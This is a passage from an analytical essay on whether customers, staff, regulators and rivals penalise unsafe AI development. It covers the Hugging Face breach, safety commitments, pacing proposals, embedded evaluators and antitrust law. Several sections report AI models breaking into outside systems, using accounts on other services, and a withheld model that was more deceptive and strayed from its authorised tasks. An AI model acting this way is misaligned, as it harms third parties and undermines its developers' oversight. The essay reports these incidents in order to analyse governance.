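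OpenAI's customers were unharmed, since their data was safe and the products kept working. The victims were bystanders, as in the pollution studies, so the expected reputational loss would be small.

### Customers, costs and regulators after the incident

The best available sales data come from Ramp, an expense-management company that tracks which AI developers its American business clients pay. According to TechCentral.ie's *OpenAI regains ground in the corporate AI market*, 39 per cent of these clients paid OpenAI in May and 41 per cent paid Anthropic. Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis Part 2* puts the August figures at 39.8 and 43.8 per cent. In August, the first full month after OpenAI's admission, OpenAI still gained 0.09 percentage points, while Anthropic gained 0.34.

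Customers did not leave in large numbers, but a modest loss might not show in these figures, because both companies cut their prices around that time and the measure counts how many businesses pay a developer, not how much they spend. Customers also moved for other reasons. TechCentral.ie reported that OpenAI was growing faster than Anthropic during the third quarter, and that Ramp's economist, Ara Kharazian, linked this to products that developers liked and to the high price and data-storage terms of Anthropic's Fable model.

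Customers may have stayed because the harm fell on somebody else or because they thought other developers were no safer, and either reason would produce the same flat sales figures. *The Hugging Face hack is now a PR crisis* (Forlini, 2026) reports that Anthropic reviewed its own records after the break-in and found three unrelated cases of its models doing something similar. Amodei wrote that every leading developer should act as if the incident had happened to it. A customer who agreed with him would see little point in switching.

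The costs estimated so far are small for a company of OpenAI's size. Forlini's experts valued the computing time spent on the investigation at between $4 million and $15 million, which is at most 0.15 per cent of OpenAI's third-quarter revenue of $10 billion (Rike and Buchanan, *AI to ROI News & Analysis*, 2026). Hugging Face wanted computing power worth $100 million, or 1 per cent of that revenue, and full records of what the models had done. OpenAI had agreed to neither by late July (Constantin, *Hugging Face wants $100mn of compute from OpenAI*, 2026). Hugging Face's chief executive chose not to sue (TechSpot, *Hugging Face's CEO isn't suing OpenAI over the AI hack*, 2026).

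OpenAI's own response probably cost it more. It paused part of the training of its newest models, and in late August its largest planned training run of this kind was still on hold. OpenAI mentions "significant cost and delays" but gives no figure, and it tightened its safeguards partly because its next model was more capable. Calls for the whole industry to slow down followed. A delay like this could deter a developer more than any customer did, but only if the developer expects that it or someone else would impose one.

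Regulators had weaker grounds to act on the Hugging Face breach than its seriousness might suggest. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* that the model mainly responsible was an internal one that OpenAI never meant to release, and that European rules may not cover it.

The known damage also kept growing. In late July OpenAI (2026) added that its models had used four accounts on other services during the incident. *OpenAI's security fiasco explodes* (Marcus, 2026) reported that by 25 September, after a wider review of its models' behaviour in training and testing, the company had notified "dozens of third parties". If OpenAI had been publicly traded, an event study of the two days after its first admission would have missed most of this news.

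### A boycott over a military contract

Some users left OpenAI earlier in 2026 over conduct that had not harmed them. The company signed a contract with the Pentagon in March, and opponents started a boycott called QuitGPT, which claims millions of supporters. ChatGPT's share of the market for AI assistants fell from over 50 per cent at the start of the year to 46.4 per cent in late May, according to *ChatGPT loses majority market share for first time as rivals grow* (Shah, 2026). Enterprise DNA reports that the market-research firm Sensor Tower saw a jump in Americans uninstalling ChatGPT after the announcement and a surge in downloads of Anthropic's Claude.

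The timing of the uninstalls is good evidence that the contract drove some people away. It is much harder to tell how much of OpenAI's fall in market share the contract caused, because OpenAI was also shifting its attention away from consumer products, and the market was growing so fast that its share could fall even if it didn't lose users overall.

Businesses had begun to move towards Anthropic before the contract existed. Ramp's *Anthropic's breakout month* (2026) shows Anthropic rising from 16.7 to 19.5 per cent of businesses in January, while OpenAI slipped from 36.8 to 35.9. By April, Anthropic led by 34.4 per cent to 32.3, according to Axios' *Anthropic overtakes OpenAI in workplace AI adoption* (2026). (Ramp's later reports give higher levels for both companies, so these figures can't be compared with those for the summer.) Kharazian, in *Anthropic beats OpenAI on business adoption*,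 considers the cost of switching between the two companies' models minimal. Customers can therefore punish a developer far more easily than airlines could punish Boeing, but they can also leave for a slightly better or cheaper model, and sales figures alone don't show why they left.

The contract also differed from skipping a safety test because it was a public decision that anyone could understand and object to on the day it was announced. A missing monitor on an internal test is much harder to see, and few users would understand its significance.

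### Staff and the "race to the top"

Employees are better placed than customers to notice unsafe conduct, and leading AI researchers can easily find other jobs. Amodei argues that this gives careful developers real influence over the others. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he writes that Anthropic has recruited thousands of candidates, many of whom came because of some responsible practice, X. He asks each of them to tell the companies they turned down that X was the reason. "Almost without fail", he says, those companies become much more interested in X after a few candidates do this, a result he calls a "Race to the Top".

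The mechanism is plausible. A company that loses a candidate usually has to guess why, and may offer the next one more money. If several candidates name the same practice, the company can compare the cost of adopting it with the value of the people it is losing. But this comparison favours practices that are cheap and easy to see from outside. A rival might publish a safety report to win back ten researchers, yet refuse to delay a profitable model by six months for them. Once every developer has adopted a practice, it no longer helps Anthropic recruit, so the race continues only if someone introduces another.

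The claim is weak evidence. Amodei runs the company that it makes look good, and he asked the candidates to give this reason. The essay names no practice, rival or date, so nobody can check whether the interest led to a change. Rivals may also have adopted a practice because governments were asking for it or because they had reached the same conclusion themselves. Amodei concedes that commercial competition creates a very real race to the bottom, and that a leading company can do more to raise other companies' standards but also speeds up the whole field.

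Independent data support only the first step. The venture capital firm SignalFire reported in 2025 that engineers were eight times as likely to leave OpenAI for Anthropic as to go the other way. Anthropic clearly attracted staff, but its safety practices are only one possible reason. Another is the prospect of owning shares in a fast-growing company. A proper test would compare when each developer lost candidates over a practice with when it adopted that practice. Developers have those records but have not published them.

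Departures are just as hard to interpret. DesignRush's *The OpenAI-Anthropic Pentagon Divide and Its Impact on Agency AI Strategy* reports that OpenAI's head of robotics resigned over similar concerns days after the Pentagon deal, but that is one person. In August, a month after the Hugging Face incident became public, *Chinese open-source AI is starting to win over U.S. businesses* (Nolan, 2026) reported that OpenAI's data-centre chief had left amid a "broader exodus". The same article reports that Google DeepMind, whose models had not broken into Hugging Face, was also losing elite researchers.

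Staff can also punish a developer by telling outsiders what they know, but a former OpenAI employee told Forlini that friends still at the company had stopped talking about the incident and had probably been told not to.

### Too few accidents and too few share prices

Nobody can yet estimate an average penalty for unsafe conduct in AI, because no one has compiled comparable accidents and the losses that followed. The fraud researchers, by contrast, had 585 cases, and share prices for most of the firms. Public registers don't provide this data for AI. OECD's *Autonomous AI Agent Breaches Hugging Face Infrastructure* (2026), an entry in one of them, includes an AI-generated description that lists economic and reputational harm but gives no amount for either.

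Few leading developers have had publicly traded shares of their own. OpenAI was still preparing to list when its models broke into Hugging Face, and Forlini predicted that its handling of the incident would affect its share price. Alphabet and Meta have been listed for years, but most of their profits come from advertising. Alphabet's shares did fall about 8 per cent in one day in February 2023, after an advertisement showed its chatbot Bard making a mistake about a telescope. Microsoft had announced its own AI search engine the day before, so investors were probably worried that Google was falling behind, and a fall for that reason would encourage a company to hurry.

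Anthropic was due to list in the third week of November 2026 at a value of $1.4 trillion, according to Rike and Buchanan. Its share price will make an event study possible, but researchers may still learn little from a single accident. If the shares normally move by 2 per cent a day, a reputational loss of $28 billion would look like an ordinary daily move.

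## What AI developers have promised one another and what they did

Developers' safety promises and later actions are more direct evidence than share prices, which reflect investors' views of a developer's conduct, because they are moves in the repeated game itself. A promise can restrain rivals if they can check that it is being kept and if breaking it would hurt the developer that made it. It also matters whether the promise still holds when a rival behaves badly.

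OpenAI's 2018 charter made an unusual promise to "stop competing with and start assisting" any careful project that shared its values and came close to building artificial general intelligence first. The charter gave a better-than-even chance of success within two years as a typical trigger. In Armstrong and colleagues' one-round race, a promise like this would reduce corner-cutting, because a team that would gladly help the winner loses less by coming second. But OpenAI alone judges whether a rival is careful enough and close enough, and it faces no penalty if it never finds one. In July 2026, employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which stated that their companies believed they could be close to automating AI research, but OpenAI was still competing with all the others.

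### Promises to governments

In July 2023 seven companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House, including to test models before release and to protect model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Nine more companies joined later. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), Jennifer Wang and colleagues scored all sixteen on what they had disclosed. OpenAI scored highest, at 83 per cent, but the average was a little over half. The average for protecting model weights was 17 per cent, and eleven companies scored zero. A company may do more than it discloses, especially about security, so the scores are a better guide to what outsiders could check than to what the companies did.

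At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies, including China's Zhipu AI, promised to publish by February 2025 the level of risk they would consider intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model at all if they couldn't keep its risks below that level. By March 2025 there were twenty signatories, and METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, listed twelve of them as having published policies. That same month Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro, some weeks before it published a safety report on the model. Sixty British parliamentarians later accused Google of breaking its Seoul promise. Google replied that it was honouring its commitments, and nobody had the authority to settle the dispute.

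### Safeguards that depend on rivals

Since April 2025, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, its policy on severe risks, has allowed the company to lower its safeguards if it can confirm that another developer has released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first judge that doing so wouldn't meaningfully raise the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change and keep its safeguards "at a level more protective than the other AI developer".

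Suppose two developers follow this rule, and their safeguards rate 8 and 7 out of 10. The more careful one may weaken its safeguards to just above 7, but the other may not weaken its own, so they can't push each other any lower. If a third developer that doesn't follow the rule releases an equally dangerous model with safeguards rated 3, however, both may drop to just above 3.

Tit for tat also answers bad conduct in kind, but its purpose is to make bad conduct unprofitable. OpenAI's stated reason for its clause is that its safeguards achieve less once a rival has introduced the danger. The clause may still deter a little, because a rival that planned to skip its tests would lose some of its head start if OpenAI then moved faster. But OpenAI only says that it may respond, and moving faster would put just as much pressure on developers that had kept their safeguards.

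Anthropic reached a similar position differently, by rewriting its policy in February 2026. The older policy, according to Williams and Freund's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, required certain safeguards at each level of capability and committed Anthropic to pausing development if it couldn't provide them. The July version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates what the company plans to do regardless of its rivals from more ambitious recommendations for the whole industry, which it won't commit to following alone. Anthropic argues that if one developer paused while others carried on, those with the weakest protections would set the pace, but it acknowledges that this had not yet happened. Its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, told Time that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining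 safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*.

The two lists differ most for models that could automate AI research. Anthropic recommends that any developer with such models make a strong argument that even a leading state could not use or steal them to cause a catastrophe. Its own plan is to fund ambitious security research, keep and analyse logs of all critical development work, and publish assessments of its models' behaviour for outside review. Unlike the recommendation, the plan mostly specifies activities rather than a result. Responsible Care's codes also specified activities, and they did little to reduce pollution.

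Anthropic also promised to try to keep to the industry recommendations when it can be confident that the other relevant developers are doing so too. It will delay dangerous models, but only for as long as it believes it has a "significant lead" over its rivals, according to Atlas Daily's *Anthropic Rewrites Safety Pledge*, which cites Axios. In Fudenberg and Koh's pacing strategy, a leader likewise waits for its rival to catch up, but both firms continue pacing once they are level. Anthropic's promise to delay no longer applies once it stops believing it has a significant lead.

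Anthropic's promise to match others' good conduct is closer to reciprocity than OpenAI's clause, because it gives rivals something to gain by improving. It is also hard to trigger. If five developers each independently have a 90 per cent chance of following the recommendations, there is only a 59 per cent chance that all five do, and Anthropic would still need evidence from inside each company. If two developers each wait until they are confident of the other, both can keep waiting even though both are willing to act. OpenAI's clause mainly allows it to lower its standards partway towards those of the least careful developer, within useful limits.

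Critics saw the February rewrite as a broken promise. A commenter in the LessWrong discussion of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* called the change from an unconditional to a conditional policy "massive". That slightly overstates how firm the old policy was, because since October 2024 a footnote had allowed Anthropic to lower its required safeguards if a rival passed a danger threshold without equivalent safeguards. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reports a more damaging response, that if Anthropic couldn't make such a commitment, no one else should be expected to. Customers seem to have cared less, since Anthropic's share of American business clients kept rising that spring.

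Breaking some of these promises now carries a small legal penalty. Since January 2026, California's SB 53 has required large developers to publish a safety framework, and the state can fine a developer that breaks its own framework up to $1 million per violation, or 0.01 per cent of OpenAI's third-quarter revenue. Anthropic has a separate document for complying with the law, so a breach of its more ambitious *Responsible Scaling Policy* wouldn't necessarily lead to a fine.

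### From a staff petition to nine hours in September

The employees who signed the July statement asked the US government for help with pacing, but did not promise to slow down themselves. The names on the statement mattered at least as much as the request, and included Amodei, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, and Google DeepMind's chief strategy officer. John Schulman, chief scientist of the start-up Thinking Machines, wrote that he signed because the statement helped establish common knowledge, and that he wanted companies to start designing ways to coordinate before the government got involved.

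Something is common knowledge when everyone knows it, knows that the others know it, and so on. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a developer that thinks the danger is low will race whatever its rival threatens. Each company could see from the signatures that senior people at its rivals took the danger seriously, which made it less likely that a rival would race because it saw no danger. The signatures did not show that any rival would act on that belief. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote in the same place that no one was willing to stop unilaterally.

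Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* at 10 a.m. on Saturday 12 September. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) records how other AI leaders responded that day. An hour after publication, Elon Musk, head of the AI developer SpaceXAI (formerly xAI), posted "Dario is right." At 12.30 p.m. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, agreed that developers needed to pace the frontier. At 7 p.m. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind wrote that the direction was correct but the details needed working through.

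Musk and Hassabis named no steps their companies would take. Altman, however, called Amodei's proposal for embedded evaluators a "great idea" and said OpenAI would do the same, according to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026). His response came within days and is the clearest case in 2026 of one developer publicly matching another's safety commitment.

Altman also announced that weekend that OpenAI wouldn't sell shares to the public that year because it had too much safety work to do. He was not responding to Amodei, as he had said the same in an interview the day before the essay appeared. Anthropic did not follow him and listed on 19 November, raising $81 billion in the largest public offering on record, as Ortutay (2026) reports in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*.

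The companies also all faced the same outside pressure. The Hugging Face incident had happened two months earlier, an Anthropic researcher had just resigned with a public warning, and members of Congress wanted to act before the November elections. Berkowitz suggests that publicly putting safety first may have been the industry's only way to avoid a crackdown on terms set by others. Four rivals that fear the same regulator can change course on the same day even if none of them is rewarding or punishing another.

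### The White House Accord

On 29 September OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The one-page document calls for four layers of controls and auditing, including outside evaluators and independent oversight by company boards. President Trump called the accord "morally binding" and praised the industry's "tremendous self-policing" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). Amodei told reporters that the accord was only a start.

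The Accord brought in companies that had previously only expressed agreement, and it gave them a common standard they could coordinate around. But it is voluntary, and its references to future laws are vague. A signatory that admits an evaluator for an afternoon and one that hosts an evaluator for a year could both claim to have complied. The nuclear industry's inspection system worked better partly because a regulator could close a plant.

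That same day, as OpenAI was launching a range of more independent AI products, the New York Times reported that its executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before its models began hacking outside systems. An outside evaluator with the right access might also have seen those warnings, but under the Accord the executives could still have ignored them.

### Evaluators with office badges

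Amodei proposes that evaluators from an independent organisation such as METR work inside the developer, with offices, access badges and company laptops, instead of visiting only before each release. They would check whether the developer kept its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine the training process as well as the finished model. Amodei compares them to the supervisors that regulators sometimes place inside banks.

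This is the promise best suited to a repeated game, because Anthropic made it without waiting for anyone else and the evaluators can see whether Anthropic keeps it. It also makes other promises easier to check, since someone inside can see a secret rush to build a model long before that model goes on sale. Earlier detection lets firms sustain restraint in a wider range of conditions. Amodei wrote that Anthropic had begun working with embedded evaluators by the end of November.

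How much rivals can rely on outside evaluations depends on who hires the evaluators and what they may publish. A bank supervisor answers to a regulator with legal powers, but an evaluator whom a company admits voluntarily may have to leave if the company changes its mind, and will probably want to be invited back. Anthropic says that since April 2026 its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to hold the company to its public mission, has had the power to request outside reviews of its published risk reports and to approve the reviewer. This makes reviewers somewhat independent of Anthropic's managers, but not of the company.

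Rivals also need to know what the evaluators find so that they can respond to a breach. Evaluators who report only to their host company may help it catch mistakes, but rivals won't see the findings, and reporting everything may give away trade secrets. Evaluators could instead publish a short answer to a fixed question, such as whether the company began a large training run before the date it had announced. The answers would be easier to compare if the same organisation had evaluators inside several companies.

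### Holding a model back

Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported on 28 September that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October. OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests, which examine whether a model behaves as its developers intend. According to the Journal, the model was more deceptive and had more trouble keeping to its authorised tasks.

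OpenAI gave up a release without asking its rivals to do the same, so this looks like restraint in the strict sense. But customers don't want a model that deceives them either, so OpenAI may have been protecting its sales as well as the public. Its customers also waited two months at most, because OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

Axios reported on 24 November that OpenAI and Anthropic had internal models far more powerful than anything they sold. Many employees no longer believed these models could be released safely, and some were debating whether future models should stay inside the companies. Anthropic responded that keeping a model internal does not make it safe.

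A model that its developer uses only internally is harder for rivals to deal with than no model at all. It earns nothing from customers, but it can write code and run experiments for its successor. A developer could therefore cancel one release after another, win praise for restraint, and still build a lead, so a count of delayed releases can't show whether development has slowed. Fudenberg and Koh assume that a new capability is useless and harmless until the firm deploys it, but neither part of that assumption seems true any longer.

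### Two weeks and six weeks

Amodei's second essay, of 30 November, deals with internal use. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, lists the steps Anthropic is taking on its own, which Amodei calls experiments rather than permanent commitments.

| Anthropic's step | Who could check it? |
|---|---|
| For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it will not use the model for research on making future models more capable | Only someone with access to internal logs |
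| It will start pretraining its next model, the longest stage of training, at least six weeks late, in January | Evaluators inside, or perhaps a supplier of computing power |
| It is moving over 100 more technical staff to alignment, security and safeguards | Staff, and recruiters at other companies |
| It will not put new frontier models on general release until its filters against misuse improve | Anyone can see a release, but only testers can judge the filters |

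Olle Häggström, a Swedish mathematician, considers the 14 days absurdly short. In Häggström (2026), *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, he supposes six more generations of models remain before the company loses control. Six waits of 14 days would then delay that loss by 84 days.

Even 84 days overstates the delay, as Häggström says himself, because it assumes that no progress happens during the wait. Anthropic's researchers can keep using the previous model. If the new model would make their research 20 per cent faster, they lose only about 2.3 days of progress by waiting two weeks for it. If it would double their speed, they lose seven days. The rule therefore slows a developer most when each model speeds up research a lot, which is also when a small lead is most likely to become decisive. That is a good feature, but a two-week wait is too short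 for it to have much effect.

Amodei wants the law to require a longer wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first. Anthropic won't adopt that wait alone. Häggström argues that a company on course to destroy the world should take any delay it can get, unconditionally. Amodei and Häggström disagree partly about how rivals would respond. In *Racing to Ruin*, a firm that stops can lead its rival to stop too, while in the model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, a firm that drops out expects the others to carry on. No leading developer has tried a long unilateral stop, so there is no direct evidence of how rivals would react.

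The six-week delay is a larger sacrifice. Amodei notes that American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. If Anthropic's lead over a rival were three months, six weeks would use up nearly half of it. He said no particular incident caused the delay, so it was not a response to a rival's breach and did not depend on a rival doing the same.

Anthropic's shares rose by about 8 per cent in early trading on the news, according to Parekh. This is some evidence that shareholders do not punish every delay, though one day's move proves little.

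Two developers have slowed some of their own work. OpenAI paused part of its training after the Hugging Face incident and held back a release, and Anthropic has postponed a training run. OpenAI seems to have moved first on holding back models, and Anthropic on evaluators and limiting internal use. Outsiders can't tell from the announcements whether the frontier as a whole is advancing more slowly, because a delay can only be measured against the schedule a company would otherwise have kept, which is secret. Researchers also keep improving their methods while a training run waits, so the run may make up some of the lost time when it starts.

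Developers would also need to agree on what to measure. Amodei credits OpenAI with proposing a capability metric based on perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. Without a shared metric that lets an evaluator check whether a company has exceeded an agreed rate of progress, each company can describe its own pace as careful.

### What competition law allows

Amodei wrote in September that some useful forms of coordination would be "legally challenging" without government support. Altman said that OpenAI didn't need to wait for an exemption from antitrust law before it dealt with safety. Both can be right, because the law treats a company's own actions very differently from its agreements with competitors.

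The Sherman Act of 1890 prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade in the United States. Courts condemn agreements to fix prices, limit output or divide up customers without hearing any justification. They judge most other agreements under a "rule of reason", weighing how much an agreement harms competition against how much it helps. If rival developers agreed to release fewer models, or to release them later, a court might well treat the agreement as a limit on output.

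Safety is a poor defence to an antitrust charge. In 1978 a society of engineers told the Supreme Court that it had banned competitive bidding because low bids would lead to dangerous buildings. The Court refused to consider whether that was true. It held that under the Sherman Act a defendant can't justify an agreement by arguing that competition itself is harmful, and that only Congress can make an exception. The argument for pacing, that competition makes developers less safe, is close to the one the Court rejected.

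Support from the President isn't enough for antitrust immunity either. When oil companies argued in 1940 that federal officials had known about and approved of their scheme to prop up petrol prices, the Supreme Court held that informal approval didn't protect them. A private agreement between the Accord's signatories to slow down would face the same difficulty. The institutions that helped cartels last are also a legal risk, as in 1936, when the Court upheld a ban on much of the Sugar Institute's system.

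Regulators have good reasons to watch safety agreements closely. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust better than the law required. The carmakers had the technology and used their talks to hold it back. AI developers who agree on a common testing standard could do the same if they also agree, openly or not, not to test beyond it.

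European law more readily permits agreements with public benefits. In 2000 the Commission allowed the makers of nearly all washing machines sold in Europe to agree to stop producing the least efficient ones, because the savings on electricity and lower pollution outweighed the loss of choice. An agreement to withhold models that fail a published safety test is fairly similar. An agreement to slow down every model is harder to defend, since buyers would lose good products along with dangerous ones.

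Several kinds of cooperation carry much less risk in both places. Companies can share research on safety and help an independent body write standards, as long as they don't use either to agree on prices or release dates. In the United States they can lobby together for a law that binds them all, even one that reduces competition, and they can ask the Justice Department in advance whether it would challenge a plan. They can also act alone and hope others follow, as Anthropic did with evaluators.

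Public announcements still carry some legal risk, however. In 2006 the Federal Trade Commission accused Valassis, a publisher of newspaper coupons, of using a call with investors to invite its only rival to end a price war. Valassis settled. An essay that proposes safety rules to governments is very different from that call, but it would be more similar if a chief executive named a date on which the company would slow down provided two named rivals did too. The law thus discourages the precise conditional promises that would work best in a repeated game.

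### Protecting incumbents

David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, suspects that pacing is a bid for "regulatory capture", in which an industry uses regulation to protect itself. Leading developers can afford evaluators and safety reports that a start-up can't. A limit on the pace of progress could also preserve developers' current positions, much as the vitamin producers' quotas fixed their market shares.

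In September, Sacks dared OpenAI and Anthropic to pace themselves without waiting for the government, and said that if they didn't, everyone would know what they were really after. Anthropic has since paced itself to a modest extent. Its critics can reply that it adopted by itself a two-week wait that does little harm to its position, and left the more damaging wait to a law that would also bind its competitors. But a sincere company that expected to lose its lead by acting alone would do the same, so Sacks's test can't show whether Anthropic is sincere.

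Anthropic's proposals are better evidence of whether it wants protection from competition. Its proposed rules would apply only to companies at or near the frontier, so making those companies wait before using new models would give smaller rivals time to catch up. Amodei also wants states to remain free to pass stricter laws and companies to stay liable for harm they cause through carelessness, even if they have obeyed every rule. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026), Mowshowitz, who often criticizes Anthropic, strongly agrees with both positions. A company that wanted protection would usually ask for a single national rule and a shield against lawsuits. The rules could still become protective later, when lobbyists and officials decide which companies count as near the frontier.

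### Marking one's own homework

Critics also object that a company shouldn't decide whether it has kept its own promises. In October 2024 Anthropic reported that it had fallen short of its policy in several small ways, for example by finishing one set of evaluations three days after a three-month deadline. It judged that these lapses had posed minimal risk, and it extended the interval to six months. Outsiders might never have known about the lapses if Anthropic hadn't reported them. The longer interval may have produced better tests, but a company isn't under much restraint if it can extend a deadline after missing it.

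Anthropic has also moved in the other direction. In April 2026 it stated explicitly that it may pause development even when its policy doesn't require it to. In November it activated part of the policy just before its shares went on sale, according to Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026), which summarises a Financial Times report. The Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, nonetheless condemned the company for racing towards AI that can build itself.

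Mowshowitz objects that if Anthropic sets a good example while leading the field, it pushes its rivals to be both safer and faster, and he thinks its safety standard is still far too low to justify the extra speed. He also doubts that Anthropic can reliably influence rivals through job candidates, since people who want to fit in at Anthropic may praise its safety practices whether or not those practices drew them there. Amodei maintains that Anthropic has reduced the overall risk and has repeatedly given up revenue or part of its lead to do so.

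Nobody in this dispute argues that self-policing is enough. Amodei's proposed law would require testing by government agencies or organisations that they license, with the power to block both training and release. Voluntary promises may help bring such a law about, even if no rival ever retaliates over a breach. According to *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* on the Effective Altruism Forum, one hope behind company policies was that governments would treat widely adopted practices as a minimum for regulation.

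### Developers outside the group

None of the Accord's six signatories is Chinese, and Berkowitz found no similar change in attitude among developers in China. A developer outside such agreements has no promise to break, and if it is close enough behind the others, it gains whenever they slow down. Chinese vitamin C producers were in a similar position when their growing output helped bring down a cartel they had never joined.

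Amodei argues that democracies can slow down, but by no more than their lead over China, which he says is rarely more than six to twelve months for American developers. If the law imposed a 90-day wait on each new model, and each model doubled the speed of research, each wait would set developers back 45 days, because they would keep working at half the speed the new model allows. The lead would then last for four to eight generations of models. If developers stopped all progress during each wait, it would last for only two to four. He would extend the lead by tightening controls on the chips that China can buy.

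This gives time for a wider agreement but doesn't replace one. Amodei thinks that a ban on a few obviously dangerous uses, such as helping to make biological weapons, would be the easiest to agree with China. Joint standards for testing models before release would be harder, and a limit on self-improving AI systems would be harder still. The two governments have taken steps towards a hotline for reporting incidents. A hotline could help each side learn of an accident sooner and tell it from an attack, though it wouldn't bind either side to slow down.

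Zhipu's signature in Seoul shows that a Chinese company may be willing to make the same public promises as its American rivals. Getting any of them to accept inspectors would be much harder. One inducement, which Anthropic suggests in its recommendations for the industry, is that developers under a credible common regime would no longer have to guard their models against theft by one another. Security against a well-funded rival is expensive, so each member would save money from the first day and would lose that saving if it broke the rules.
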